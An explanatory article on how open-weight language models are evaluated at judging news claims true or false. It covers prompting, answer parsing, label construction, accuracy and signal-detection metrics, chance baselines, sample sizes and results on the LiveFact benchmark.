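# How well open-weight language models judge whether news claims are true or false

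## What it means to ask a model whether a news claim is true

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models, and people ask them about the news. Researchers test the models by showing them a news claim (a sentence or two about a reported event or public matter that someone could check), asking for a verdict such as True or False, and counting how often the verdict matches the claim's existing label.

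Some of the scores are poor. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), which covers 61,514 claims, reports an accuracy of 53% for Mixtral 8x7B. Random guessing would get about 50% if true and false claims were equally common. The score may reflect what the model has learned about the world, but several of the steps that produce it have little to do with knowledge of the news.

### Open-weight models and why researchers test them

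Mixtral is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights. These are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Under the stricter definition in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026), the publisher must also supply the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens, the units the model works with), a full account of the model's architecture, and enough code for a user to run the model on any input and see every probability it calculates.

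A model can be open-weight without being open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) reserves "open source" for models whose weights are released along with other essentials, such as source code and training data, on terms that let people freely use and change them. Well-known open-weight families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. According to the OECD's *AI openness*, more than half of the foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) commercially available in 2025 had open weights.

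Open-weight models appeal to researchers mainly because a downloaded model stays the same, whereas a company can change a closed model overnight. Michaelov and colleagues describe a test on prime numbers that researchers gave to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Results shifted by as much as 60% between versions. Nobody can now repeat the GPT-3.5 half of the test, because both versions are no longer available. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar shift within a single day in a GPT model's predictions of a physical property of materials, after an undocumented update.

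A closed chat service may also contain more than a model. Michaelov and colleagues point out that the provider can add hidden instructions, filters or a web search. The web search matters a great deal for news claims, because if the service looks up the story, the test no longer measures the model alone. Open weights let a researcher run the model by itself and see the probabilities behind a verdict, which chat services do not show.

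Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025) tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters (roughly, weights) in *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, because they had in mind watchdog groups and non-profits with small budgets. In *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (2025), researchers ran three open-weight models of 12 to 20 billion parameters on standard desktop hardware with 24 GB of memory, so that journalists could search confidential documents without sending them to an outside company. The study tested document search rather than true-or-false judgement, and the three models differed substantially in reliability. But a newsroom with such a machine may well try it on a doubtful claim.

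Even with open weights, a test may not be perfectly repeatable, because different hardware, different software, or rounding the weights to save memory can change the output. Most developers also do not release their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included the test claims.

### One claim on its way through the test

An invented example is the claim "A dockers' strike closed the port of Marseille for nine days in March." If the strike closed the port for only four days, the correct label is False.

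The researcher first puts the claim into a prompt, the text that the model receives, usually with a question and a rule about the form of the answer. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026) tells the model to act as an experienced fact-checking analyst, gives it the title and text of a news item, and asks for a 1 if the item is more likely fake and a 0 otherwise. The model may reply with nothing else, and the prompt explicitly rules out uncertainty. This format, in which the model must pick one of the offered labels and may not decline, is called a forced choice.

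Other tests let the model abstain, either by declining to give a verdict or by answering that the matter is uncertain. The models in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* could return "No verdict". The closed model GPT-4o did so for 43% of the claims and had an accuracy of 73%. Those two figures add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy must cover only the claims that got a verdict. Mixtral's accuracy of 53% therefore excludes the 37% of claims on which it gave no verdict.

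Suppose the Marseille prompt is a forced choice between True and False. The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Say it assigns 0.46 to "True" and 0.31 to "False", and spreads the remaining 0.23 over thousands of other tokens, such as a "The" that would begin a full sentence. A researcher can take the verdict straight from these numbers. One common measure, P(True), is simply the 0.46. Another sets "True" against "False" alone:

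0.46 / (0.46 + 0.31) ≈ 0.60

If any score above 0.5 counts as a verdict of True, these two measures give opposite verdicts from the same model calculation. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compared them on general factual statements in English, not on news. Given one true and one false statement chosen at random, the normalised measure ranked the true one higher about 74% of the time, and plain P(True) did so about 62% of the time.

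Most tests ignore the probabilities and let the model write. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a monthly test built from fresh news, sets the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of words, so at zero the program always prints the most likely token, here "True". It would print the same word if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, so the printed answer doesn't show how close the probabilities were. If the program instead drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, about three runs in ten would start with "False".

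A small program called a parser then searches the model's reply for a verdict. It can easily read "True." but may well find no verdict in a reply such as "Strikes of this length do happen in Marseille, so the claim is plausible." Xu and colleagues asked for the label in double square brackets and at first cut every reply off after 128 tokens. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the two GPT-OSS models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, were cut off before they gave a label and scored close to zero. When the limit was 1,024 tokens, the larger GPT-OSS model, though itself unchanged, had the second-best average of 18 models.

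Very small models can fail simply because their answers are in the wrong format. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a rule-based parser could not read 66% of the answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter version of the European model EuroLLM on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. For the 9-billion-parameter version, the figure was zero. Fontana and colleagues got such inconsistent output when they asked for a label that they switched to a score from 0 to 100 in a fixed data format. About 1% of results still came back empty.

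What the researcher does with unreadable replies can matter more than the model's judgement. Imagine 100 claims, half of them true, and a model that gives 70 readable verdicts, 49 of them right. Three recent works, none of them about news, would score it in three ways:

| Treatment of the 30 unreadable replies | Work that uses the rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) | 70% |
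| Count them as wrong | *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) | 49% |
| Replace each with a random answer | *ABCD* (2026) | about 64% |

The same replies can thus look respectable or look like coin-tossing. A reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell which rule applied.

The last step is to compare the model's answer with the label. The model printed "True" for the Marseille claim, but the label is False, so the answer counts as an error.

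### Memory, evidence and style

"Fact-checking" and "fake news detection" are loose names, and they cover tasks that demand quite different things of a model.

A model that judges from memory receives only the claim. It can judge the Marseille claim correctly if its training data covered the strike and it remembers how long the closure lasted. Otherwise, it can be right only by luck. If the strike happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing, the model can only go by how plausible a nine-day closure sounds.

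When the prompt also contains evidence, such as a newspaper report that the port reopened after four days, the model's task is to compare two texts, and the cutoff matters much less. On one set of real claims, *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports 53% accuracy for GPT-4o without evidence and 72% for a system that gave the same model documents.

Detecting fake news from style is the oldest of these tasks. Xu and colleagues describe early programs that relied on writing style, word frequencies and sentiment. Such programs can work when hoaxes have a recognizable style. They can't judge the Marseille claim, because its style is the same whether it says "nine days" or "four days".

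In practice, the distinctions are less clear. Fontana and colleagues suspect that language models, too, may rely on stylistic cues when they have little context. The prompt in *Many Ways to Be Fake* encourages this by listing "logic, known facts, and misinformation patterns" together as grounds for the verdict, so a correct answer does not show which of them the model used.

### Where the labels come from

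Many labels come from professional fact-checkers' ratings. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced the LIAR dataset of 12,836 short statements, which editors at the American site PolitiFact had rated on six levels from "pants on fire" to "true". The programs tested at the time were given only the wording and details about the speaker, such as party and job. The best got 27% right, compared with 21% for always giving the most common label.

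Newer tests often reduce fact-checkers' rating scales to two labels, which requires judgement. Fontana and colleagues labelled "mostly true" claims as True, and labelled mixtures of true and false as False, along with "unproven" claims, even though an unproven claim may turn out to be true. About 90% of their 60,000 claims were labelled False, because fact-checkers mostly target falsehoods. To balance the labels, they drew 25 true and 25 false claims for each year from 2013 to 2023, but they could find only 30 true claims for their 2024 sample of 500.

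Researchers who need many true and false claims can write the false ones themselves. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write claims from Wikipedia sentences and alter them, for example by negating them or swapping one name for another, which produced 185,445 claims. Other annotators labeled each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo and, for the first two labels, picked out the sentences that served as evidence. These labels describe what Wikipedia establishes, which is not always the same as what is true. For example, "Shakira is Canadian" counts as NotEnoughInfo even given a sentence that calls her Colombian, since a person can hold two citizenships.

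The news version of this method changes a detail in a true headline. *NumPert* (2025) changes the numbers. For *VERITAS-NLI* (2024), researchers built a set of 692 headlines by having a small language model rewrite headlines from 2024 with negations, swapped numbers and replaced names.

Changing a detail in a headline doesn't always make it false. *Detecting Manipulated Contents Using Knowledge-Grounded Inference* (2025) gives the example of a report that at least 150 people had died in protests in Bangladesh. A smaller number would leave the sentence true, so the number has to be raised, and a person has to check the result. The Marseille example has the same problem, since a port that closed for four days also, read literally, closed for three. Rewriting can also leave traces in the text. In *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (2024), the true news items averaged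 about 41 words and the falsified versions 53, so a program that only counted words might do better than chance.

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) were dissatisfied with artificial claims, so they built *AVeriTeC* from 4,568 real ones that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. It adds a fourth label for conflicting evidence and for true statements that mislead by omission. Annotators could use only web documents published before the claim, as far as search dates could ensure this. The claims are in date order, so a model whose training cutoff falls before the test portion cannot have read about those claims in training. The test portion ends in December 2021, so this protection does not cover models trained since then.

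Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by having a language model write new claims from recent reports. They collected 737 news events for November 2025, and OpenAI's o4-mini turned these into 4,392 claims, about a third each real, fake and ambiguous. The researchers themselves reviewed every claim at least three times. The events are recent, but the wording of an invented claim can still hint that it is fake. One fake claim, about Chinese astronauts stranded in orbit, cites "a leaked internal bulletin" on their dwindling oxygen, and a wary reader might distrust that phrase without knowing anything about the mission.

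A published result would include the wrong verdict on Marseille as one more error in a percentage, and would not show whether the model's memory, the prompt, the parser or the label was at fault. A score near 50% therefore doesn't show which step produced it.

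## How true/false accuracy is scored, and what counts as chance

With two labels and no unreadable replies, every verdict falls into one of four groups. Take a test with 100 true and 100 false claims, on which a model says "True" to 10 of the true claims and 2 of the false ones:

| | Model says "True" | Model says "False" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 true claims | 10 hits | 90 misses |
| 100 false claims | 2 false alarms | 98 correct rejections |

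The four names come from signal detection theory, which psychologists devised to study perception and some now use to study why people believe fake news. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* sorts people's answers to true and false information into the same four groups.

### Scores from one table

Accuracy is the share of all claims that the model got right:

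accuracy = (hits + correct rejections) / all claims = (10 + 98) / 200 = 54%

The table shows that the model got 10% of the true claims right and 98% of the false ones. Tossing a coin would get about 50% of each right, so the model's answers look nothing like coin tosses, even though its overall accuracy of 54% is close to chance. The accuracy on true claims is the hit rate, H. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false claims that the model called true, here 2%, so the accuracy on false claims is 1 − F.

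Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two class accuracies:

balanced accuracy = [H + (1 − F)] / 2 = (10% + 98%) / 2 = 54%

Balanced accuracy equals plain accuracy here only because the set has as many true claims as false ones. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) calls it macro recall and interprets it as the probability that the model correctly judges a claim chosen by picking a label at random, then picking a random claim with that label.

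Many papers report macro F1 instead. For each label, F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it gives that label) with recall (the accuracy on claims that carry the label):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, "True" has a precision of 10/12 and a recall of 10%, so its F1 is 0.18. "False" has a precision of 98/188 and a recall of 98%, so its F1 is 0.68. Macro F1 is the mean of the two, 0.43. A second formula, also called macro F1, averages the precisions and the recalls separately and then combines the two averages, which gives 0.60 for this table. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) shows that the two versions can rank the same systems differently. Opitz checked 42 overview papers from recent language-processing competitions and found a formula for the chosen metric in only 24% of them.

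The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how strongly verdicts and labels go together, from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation:

MCC = (hits × correct rejections − misses × false alarms) / √("True" verdicts × "False" verdicts × true claims × false claims)

= (10 × 98 − 90 × 2) / √(12 × 188 × 100 × 100) ≈ 0.17

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) needs more than the table. It uses a score for every claim, such as the probability that the model assigns to the word "True". Set a threshold and count every claim above it as a "True" verdict. As the threshold comes down, H and F both climb from 0 to 1, and the ROC curve plots one against the other. The area under the curve has a convenient meaning:

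AUC = P(a random true claim scores higher than a random false one) + ½ × P(the two scores are equal)

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Srey and colleagues used AUC to compare their two ways of reading a model's probabilities. AUC covers every possible threshold, so a badly placed one cannot lower it. That advantage disappears if a researcher has only the printed verdicts, because AUC then equals balanced accuracy, which is 0.54 in the example.

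### Three models, nearly one score

Here is the same test with two more models, one that tosses a coin and one that answers "False" to everything.

| Model | True claims called "True" | False claims called "True" | Accuracy | Macro F1 (mean of F1s) | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random (typical result) | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always says "False" | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.33 | 0 by convention |
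| Separates claims, with a badly set threshold | 10 | 2 | 54% | 0.43 | 0.17 |

Accuracy barely distinguishes the three. Macro F1 separates them, but it ranks the coin first, ahead of the only model whose verdicts depend on the claims, because one-sided answering sharply lowers the score. MCC ranks them correctly, although 0.17 is easy to dismiss as noise.

Real models produce the same pattern. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on yes-or-no logic questions, such as whether something probable must also be possible. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 54.8%. It was right on 94% of the questions whose answer was "Yes" and about 10% of those whose answer was "No", because it said "Yes" to nearly everything. Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.3% without favoring "Yes", and was right a little under half the time on both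 kinds of question.

Hasan and colleagues report the competence floor, which is a model's accuracy on true claims or on false claims, whichever is lower. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and guessing by coin flip scores 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models score above 0.5. The floor is a good measure of whether anyone should use a model's answers as they stand. The third model in the table would score only 0.10, but the floor cannot show whether that model could tell true claims from false ones with a better threshold.

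### Separating the claims and setting the threshold

Signal detection theory measures a model's ability to tell true claims from false ones separately from its tendency to answer "True". It assumes that each claim produces some amount of evidence, a single number that tends to be higher for true claims, and that the model answers "True" whenever this number exceeds a threshold. In the simplest version, the evidence for true claims and the evidence for false claims follow normal distributions with the same spread. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the means of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those means.

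Put the midpoint at zero. The centres then lie at d′/2 and −d′/2. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and z for its inverse. A true claim clears the threshold with probability Φ(d′/2 − c), and a false one with probability Φ(−d′/2 − c). So z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting one from the other gives the sensitivity, and adding them gives the criterion:

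d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* applies exactly these formulas to people judging true and false headlines. For the example, z(0.10) ≈ −1.28 and z(0.02) ≈ −2.05, so:

d′ ≈ −1.28 + 2.05 = 0.77

c ≈ (1.28 + 2.05) / 2 ≈ 1.67

A positive c means that the model is strict about saying "True". Here the threshold is so high that nine true claims in ten fall short of it. If it sat at the midpoint instead (c = 0), the model would be right on Φ(d′/2) of the claims in each class:

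Φ(0.77 / 2) ≈ 65%

The model would call about 65 of the true claims and 35 of the false ones "True". Accuracy would rise by 11 points without the model learning anything new about the news. With an open-weight model, a researcher can attempt this by lowering the probability at which a claim counts as "True". Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that choosing the threshold requires separate labelled examples. Choosing it on the test claims would inflate the measured accuracy.

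Models with similar balanced accuracy can lean in opposite directions. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models had to decide whether to call an outside tool. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but the Gemma model rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the Phi model called it most of the time, often when it shouldn't have. The two models need opposite corrections, which their balanced accuracies don't show.

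The 65% is unreliable, however, because it rests on just 12 "True" verdicts. With one false alarm instead of two, the same calculation gives 70%, and with four it gives 59%. With none, z(F) is minus infinity and the formula no longer works. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* therefore replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of headlines in that class. For 100 false claims the substitute is 0.005, which raises d′ to about 1.3, a value that depends a good deal on the correction. (The same correction gives always answering "False" a d′ of 0 and a c of 2.58, as it should.) *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) had a related problem when testing whether models could tell word pairs they had generated from pairs they had been given. Hit rates were so close to 100% that d′ and c both depended on the false-alarm rate alone and could no longer be told apart.

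The assumption of equal spread matters even more. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested it on three open-weight models by asking how well the probability of an answer to a trivia question separated right answers from wrong ones. The spreads were clearly unequal. Plotting z(H) against z(F) should give a line with slope 1 if they are equal, and the slopes ran from 0.52 to 0.84. These figures concern a model's own answers and may not carry over to news claims, but it is easy to see what they would do to the example. Let s be the slope:

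AUC = Φ( [z(H) − s × z(F)] / √(1 + s²) )

If the slope s is 1, the example's table implies an AUC of 0.71. The implied AUC falls to 0.61 if s is 0.8, and to 0.48, no better than guessing, if s is 0.6. A slope above 1 would raise the estimate. One table isn't enough to determine the slope, because it gives only one point on the line. Any conclusion that a one-sided model separates true claims from false ones should therefore rest on an AUC calculated directly from the model's probabilities.

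Dong and colleagues note that the zero point of the criterion, c, depends on the mix of examples in the test. A c of 1.67 therefore means "strict, for these 200 claims" and isn't comparable with a c from another set. The criterion also doesn't separate the possible reasons for leaning toward one answer, which include a plain preference for the word "False".

### Chance depends on the labels

A model that picks uniformly at random among m labels gets 1/m of the claims right on average. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, show that this holds no matter how common each label is. Chance accuracy is therefore 50% for two labels, 33% for the three in *LiveFact* and about 17% for the six in LIAR.

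Uniform guessing is a poor strategy when some labels are more common than others. A system that always gives the most common label scores that label's share of the claims, which is 21% on LIAR. On the claims that Fontana and colleagues collected, before they balanced them, always saying "False" would have scored about 90%. Guessing at random but saying "False" nine times in ten would have scored 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Both strategies, like uniform guessing, have a balanced accuracy of 50% on these claims, which is the main argument for reporting balanced accuracy.

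Collot and colleagues, working at Meta, had to choose between two automatic judges for spotting rule-breaking replies. The first judge was right 90% of the time and the second 85%. Only 8.3% of the 1,000 replies broke a rule, so a judge that never flagged anything would have beaten both, with 91.7% accuracy. The second judge had the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 compared with 0.75, because it caught 76% of the violations while the first caught only 57%.

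If the model from the 200-claim example judged 1,000 claims, 900 of them false, and H and F stayed at 10% and 2%, its accuracy would be 89%, one point lower than if it always answered "false". With the "better" threshold, its accuracy would drop to 65%. The strictness that lowered the model's accuracy by 11 points on the balanced set is close to the best policy when true claims are rare, so it makes little sense to call a threshold bad without saying what mix of claims the model will face. A judge who knows the mix should adjust to it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, told open-weight models what share of a set of texts an AI had written. Models with only their initial training adjusted their answers too little, and most of those with further training as assistants adjusted too much.

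Balanced accuracy also doesn't show precision, the share of "True" verdicts that are right, which readers need when deciding whether to believe one. *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) gives an example where balanced accuracy is 0.83 but only a quarter of the system's positive verdicts are right. Precision changes with the mix of true and false claims, even when balanced accuracy doesn't. In the 200-claim example, 10 of the 12 "True" verdicts are right, or 83%. In the set of 1,000, the model labels 10 true claims and 18 false ones "True", so only 36% of those verdicts are right. Balanced accuracy is 54% in both cases.

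Always giving the same answer scores 50% on a balanced set, so one-sided answering can't explain scores well below chance. Laubrock points out that a bias only moves the criterion, so sensitivity below chance means that the evidence is ordered the wrong way round, as it often was when the models judged who had written a text. A simpler explanation is unreadable replies. DeepSeek-R1 7B scored 20.2% on the logic questions because 61.5% of its replies contained no clear "Yes" or "No" and counted as errors. It was right about 52% of the time on the questions it did answer.

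A model should at least score higher than a program that gives every claim the same answer. If the false claims in a test set tend to be longer than the true ones, the model should also beat a program that judges claims only by word count. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, sets the same standard for probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations.

### How many claims it takes

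A different sample of 200 claims would have given a somewhat different accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that researchers publish the standard error, which for n independent claims and an accuracy of p is:

standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n] = √(0.54 × 0.46 / 200) ≈ 3.5 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 47% to 61%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that this method makes intervals too narrow on small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, supposed 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

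[p + k²/2n ± k √(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)] / (1 + k²/n), with k = 1.96

At 200 claims the choice hardly matters, since the Wilson interval runs from 47.1% to 60.8%. This interval includes 50%, so the accuracy alone does not rule out random guessing.

The full table is more informative. If the model's verdicts were unrelated to the labels, a split at least as lopsided as 10 against 2 would occur only about 3% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Tossing a coin for each claim would give an accuracy at least 4 points away from 50% in 29% of tests. The percentages differ because a coin-tosser's accuracy varies a lot from one test to the next, while a model that nearly always says "False" must score close to 50% when exactly half the claims are false. Four points above 50% is therefore more surprising from this model than from a coin.

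How large must a test be to tell an accuracy of 55% from one of 50%? The formula for comparing a proportion with a fixed value, which the US standards institute derives in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, depends on the risks the researcher will accept. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

n = { [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)] / 0.05 }² ≈ 783 claims

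A test needs about 1,047 claims to have a 90% chance of distinguishing 55% accuracy from the 50% expected by guessing. With 200 claims, the chance is less than 30%. Results for subgroups are even less precise. Fontana and colleagues' balanced set has 50 claims a year, so an accuracy of 55% for a single year has a 95% confidence interval of about 14 points either side.

These figures assume that claims are independent, which is often untrue in news tests. *LiveFact* has about six claims for each event, and a model with no information about an event may well get several of the claims about it wrong. Miller recommends calculating the standard error by group. Doing so made the standard error three times as large on one reading test with many questions per passage, but only 10% larger on another.

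Reporting only the best result from many prompts also raises the score expected from chance alone. Yauney and Mimno calculate that the best of ten random guessers on 100 two-label questions will score 57.5% on average. With 200 questions, the average is about 55%, so the example's 54% would be no better than chance if it came from the best of ten prompts.

Comparing models also takes large samples. In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 969 questions. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on a general-knowledge test. Even with 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were too small to distinguish from chance.

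Mixtral's 53% accuracy in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* rests on tens of thousands of verdicts, so if the claims are independent, the margin of error is only about half a point either way. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for a score above 50%. But the model may have favored one label, and always giving the same answer might have scored higher.

### The minimum a report should publish

The most important results to report are the counts of the model's answers for each label, because a reader can calculate every score in this section from them except AUC. The table of counts should have a separate column for unreadable replies, and another for abstentions if the test allows them. The share of unreadable replies and the rule for scoring them should appear next to the accuracy.

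The report should also give the score of the best constant answer on the same claims, and a 95% interval that allows for claims about the same event. For the 200-claim example, all this fits in two lines:

True claims: 10 "True", 90 "False", 0 unreadable. False claims: 2 "True", 98 "False", 0 unreadable.

Accuracy 54% (95% interval 47% to 61%, claims independent); constant answer 50%; unreadable 0%.

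## How accurate open-weight models are on news claims

The best open-weight models correctly judged about 82% of the claims in *LiveFact* when the prompt included headlines from the days around the event. Scores were much lower in tests where models had to rely on memory alone. A few models did no better than a program that gives every claim the same answer.

### Three labels and a list of headlines

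*LiveFact* contains 4,392 claims about 737 events of November 2025, each labeled Real, Fake or Ambiguous. An Ambiguous claim adds a detail that nobody can check to an event that happened. One example is the claim that China moved a spacecraft's docking by 45 minutes so that it would fall within state television's prime-time news. "Ambiguous" is the most common label by a few claims, and a model that always chose it would score 33.5%.

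Xu and colleagues gave the models each claim with a few sentences of background on the people and organisations involved and a list of news headlines with their sources and dates, but no article text. Each model judged every claim three times, first with headlines published at least three days before the event made the news, then with headlines up to the day it did, and finally with headlines up to three days later.

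| Open-weight model | Three days before | Same day | Three days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 52% | 80% | 82% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56% | 80% | 82% |
| Qwen3-30B | 55% | 75% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 71% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 69% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45% | 69% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48% | 66% | 67% |
| Qwen3-4B | 46% | 62% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 64% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 46% | 57% | 54% |
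| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 50% | 50% |
| Llama base models (1B, 3B and 70B) | 33–35% | 33% | 33% |

Llama-3.1-8B's 50% is better than chance, because the test has three labels and random guessing would score about 33%. Answering a quarter of the claims correctly and guessing at random on the rest would give 50% with three labels and 62.5% with two. By the same reasoning, 82% corresponds to about 87% with two labels. Luck is also a poor explanation for the 50%, because the margin of error would be under 4 points even if the model got all the claims about an event right or wrong together, so that only the 737 events counted as independent.

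Closed models did no better. With the latest headlines, GPT-5.1 scored 81% and GPT-5.2 scored 77%. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, given headlines up to the day of the event, called only three of 1,390 fake claims Real. It called 147 Ambiguous and returned nothing for 83, which the researchers attributed to safety filters. Accuracy counts all these errors equally, although a reader would mind a fake claim labelled Real far more than an over-cautious answer.

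Size explains only part of the ranking. Qwen3-30B beat Llama-3.3-70B, which has more than twice as many parameters. Xu and colleagues credit the "mixture of experts" design, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. But DeepSeek-V3.1 also has that design, and it scored lower than Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model without it.

DeepSeek-V3.1's 64% in November may understate its accuracy. Xu and colleagues repeated the test on eight models with 4,222 claims from December 2025. With the latest headlines, seven models scored within 3 points of their November results, while DeepSeek-V3.1 rose to 74%. Missing verdicts could explain its lower November score. When unreadable replies count as errors, they lower recall but not precision, so macro F1 can be higher than accuracy. DeepSeek's macro F1 was 0.66 in November, above its accuracy of 0.64, and 0.73 in December, slightly below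 its accuracy.

### Models that gave one label, or none

The bottom row of the table shows base models, which have had the initial training on text but not the later training to follow instructions. Llama-3.2-3B scored 33.42% at all three points in time. That is also the share of claims labeled Real (1,468 of 4,392), and the model's other scores match those of a program that always answers "Real". The two other base models in that row scored within a point or two of the same result.

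Xu and colleagues attribute this to a failure to follow the required answer format. The prompt listed "REAL" first among the three labels, which might be why these models gave that answer, though nobody has tested this. Either way, the 33% does not measure what the models know.

The base version of Llama-3.1-8B did even worse, scoring 3%, so most of its replies must have contained no readable label. The instruction-trained version scored 50%. Some of that 47-point difference might come from better judgement, but picking readable labels at random would have added 30 points.

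Not every base model fails this way. Xu and colleagues report 63% for Qwen3-8B-Base, close to the 70% for the fully trained Qwen3-8B. The same row of scores also appears under Qwen3-4B in another of their tables, so one of the two must be a copying error. Qwen3-4B has different scores in the main results, which suggests that the row belongs to Qwen3-8B-Base.

The limit on reply length affected the reasoning models most. With the latest headlines, they scored as follows under the original limit and the longer one:

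| Model | 128 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.2% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 23% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20% | 82% |

Xu and colleagues describe all three models as scoring close to zero under the shorter token limit, but only Kimi-K2-Thinking did. The two GPT-OSS models finished some of their answers. Even 1,024 tokens may have been too few for Kimi, since its macro F1 of 0.59 was still well above its accuracy. The instruction not to "think too much", which all the models received, evidently had little effect on Kimi.

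A format problem can also lower the score of a model that normally works well. An earlier version of Qwen3-30B, which can switch between reasoning and answering directly, scored 0.07%, while the later version in the main table scored 77%. Xu and colleagues suspect that their prompt didn't match the earlier version's template.

### Before the event

Three days before an event makes the news, the headlines usually can't show whether a claim about it will turn out to be true. The instruction-tuned models still scored between 41% and 56%, above the 33.5% they would get by always giving the same answer. Xu and colleagues warn that a high score on this test may reflect prior assumptions and how plausible a claim sounds.

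Their label counts make it possible to say how much of the score needs such an explanation. Human reviewers decided that the early headlines were enough to settle 346 of the real claims and 348 of the fake ones. Suppose a perfectly careful reader labelled those 694 correctly and called everything else Ambiguous. This reader would also be right about the 1,473 claims whose final label is Ambiguous:

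(694 + 1,473) / 4,392 ≈ 49%

A model that reads carefully could still score in the forties. Four models scored above 49%. The highest, gpt-oss-120b, must have given the correct final label to at least 285 claims that the reviewers thought nobody could yet settle. It may have guessed well, remembered background information, or picked up on clues in the claims' wording.

Xu and colleagues also scored the early verdicts with a second answer key, which changes the correct answer to Ambiguous for the 2,225 real and fake claims that the early headlines couldn't settle. With this key, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rises from 45% to 83%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 41% to 79%. Xu and colleagues call both models "uncertainty aware" and treat the rise as a sign of humility.

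The rise is weak evidence of that. The study's formal definition applies both keys to the same verdicts, so the models did not become more careful between the two scores. A program that always answers "Ambiguous" would go from 34% to 84%, a larger gain than any model in the study made.

Macro F1 is more useful here, because a constant answer earns nothing for the two labels it never gives. For always answering "Ambiguous", the precision is 0.842 and the recall is 1:

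macro F1 = [2 × 0.842 × 1 / (0.842 + 1) + 0 + 0] / 3 ≈ 0.30

| Early headlines, second answer key | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "Ambiguous" | 84% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83% | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65% | 0.55 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 0.54 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 58% | 0.42 |
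| gpt-oss-20b | 41% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38% | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24% | 0.34 |

None of these models is more accurate than a baseline that gives the same answer to every claim, but all of them have a higher macro F1. Qwen3-32B's accuracy is only a point below the baseline's, and its macro F1 is twice as high, so it must have identified many of the claims that the headlines could confirm or refute while usually avoiding a true-or-false verdict on the rest.

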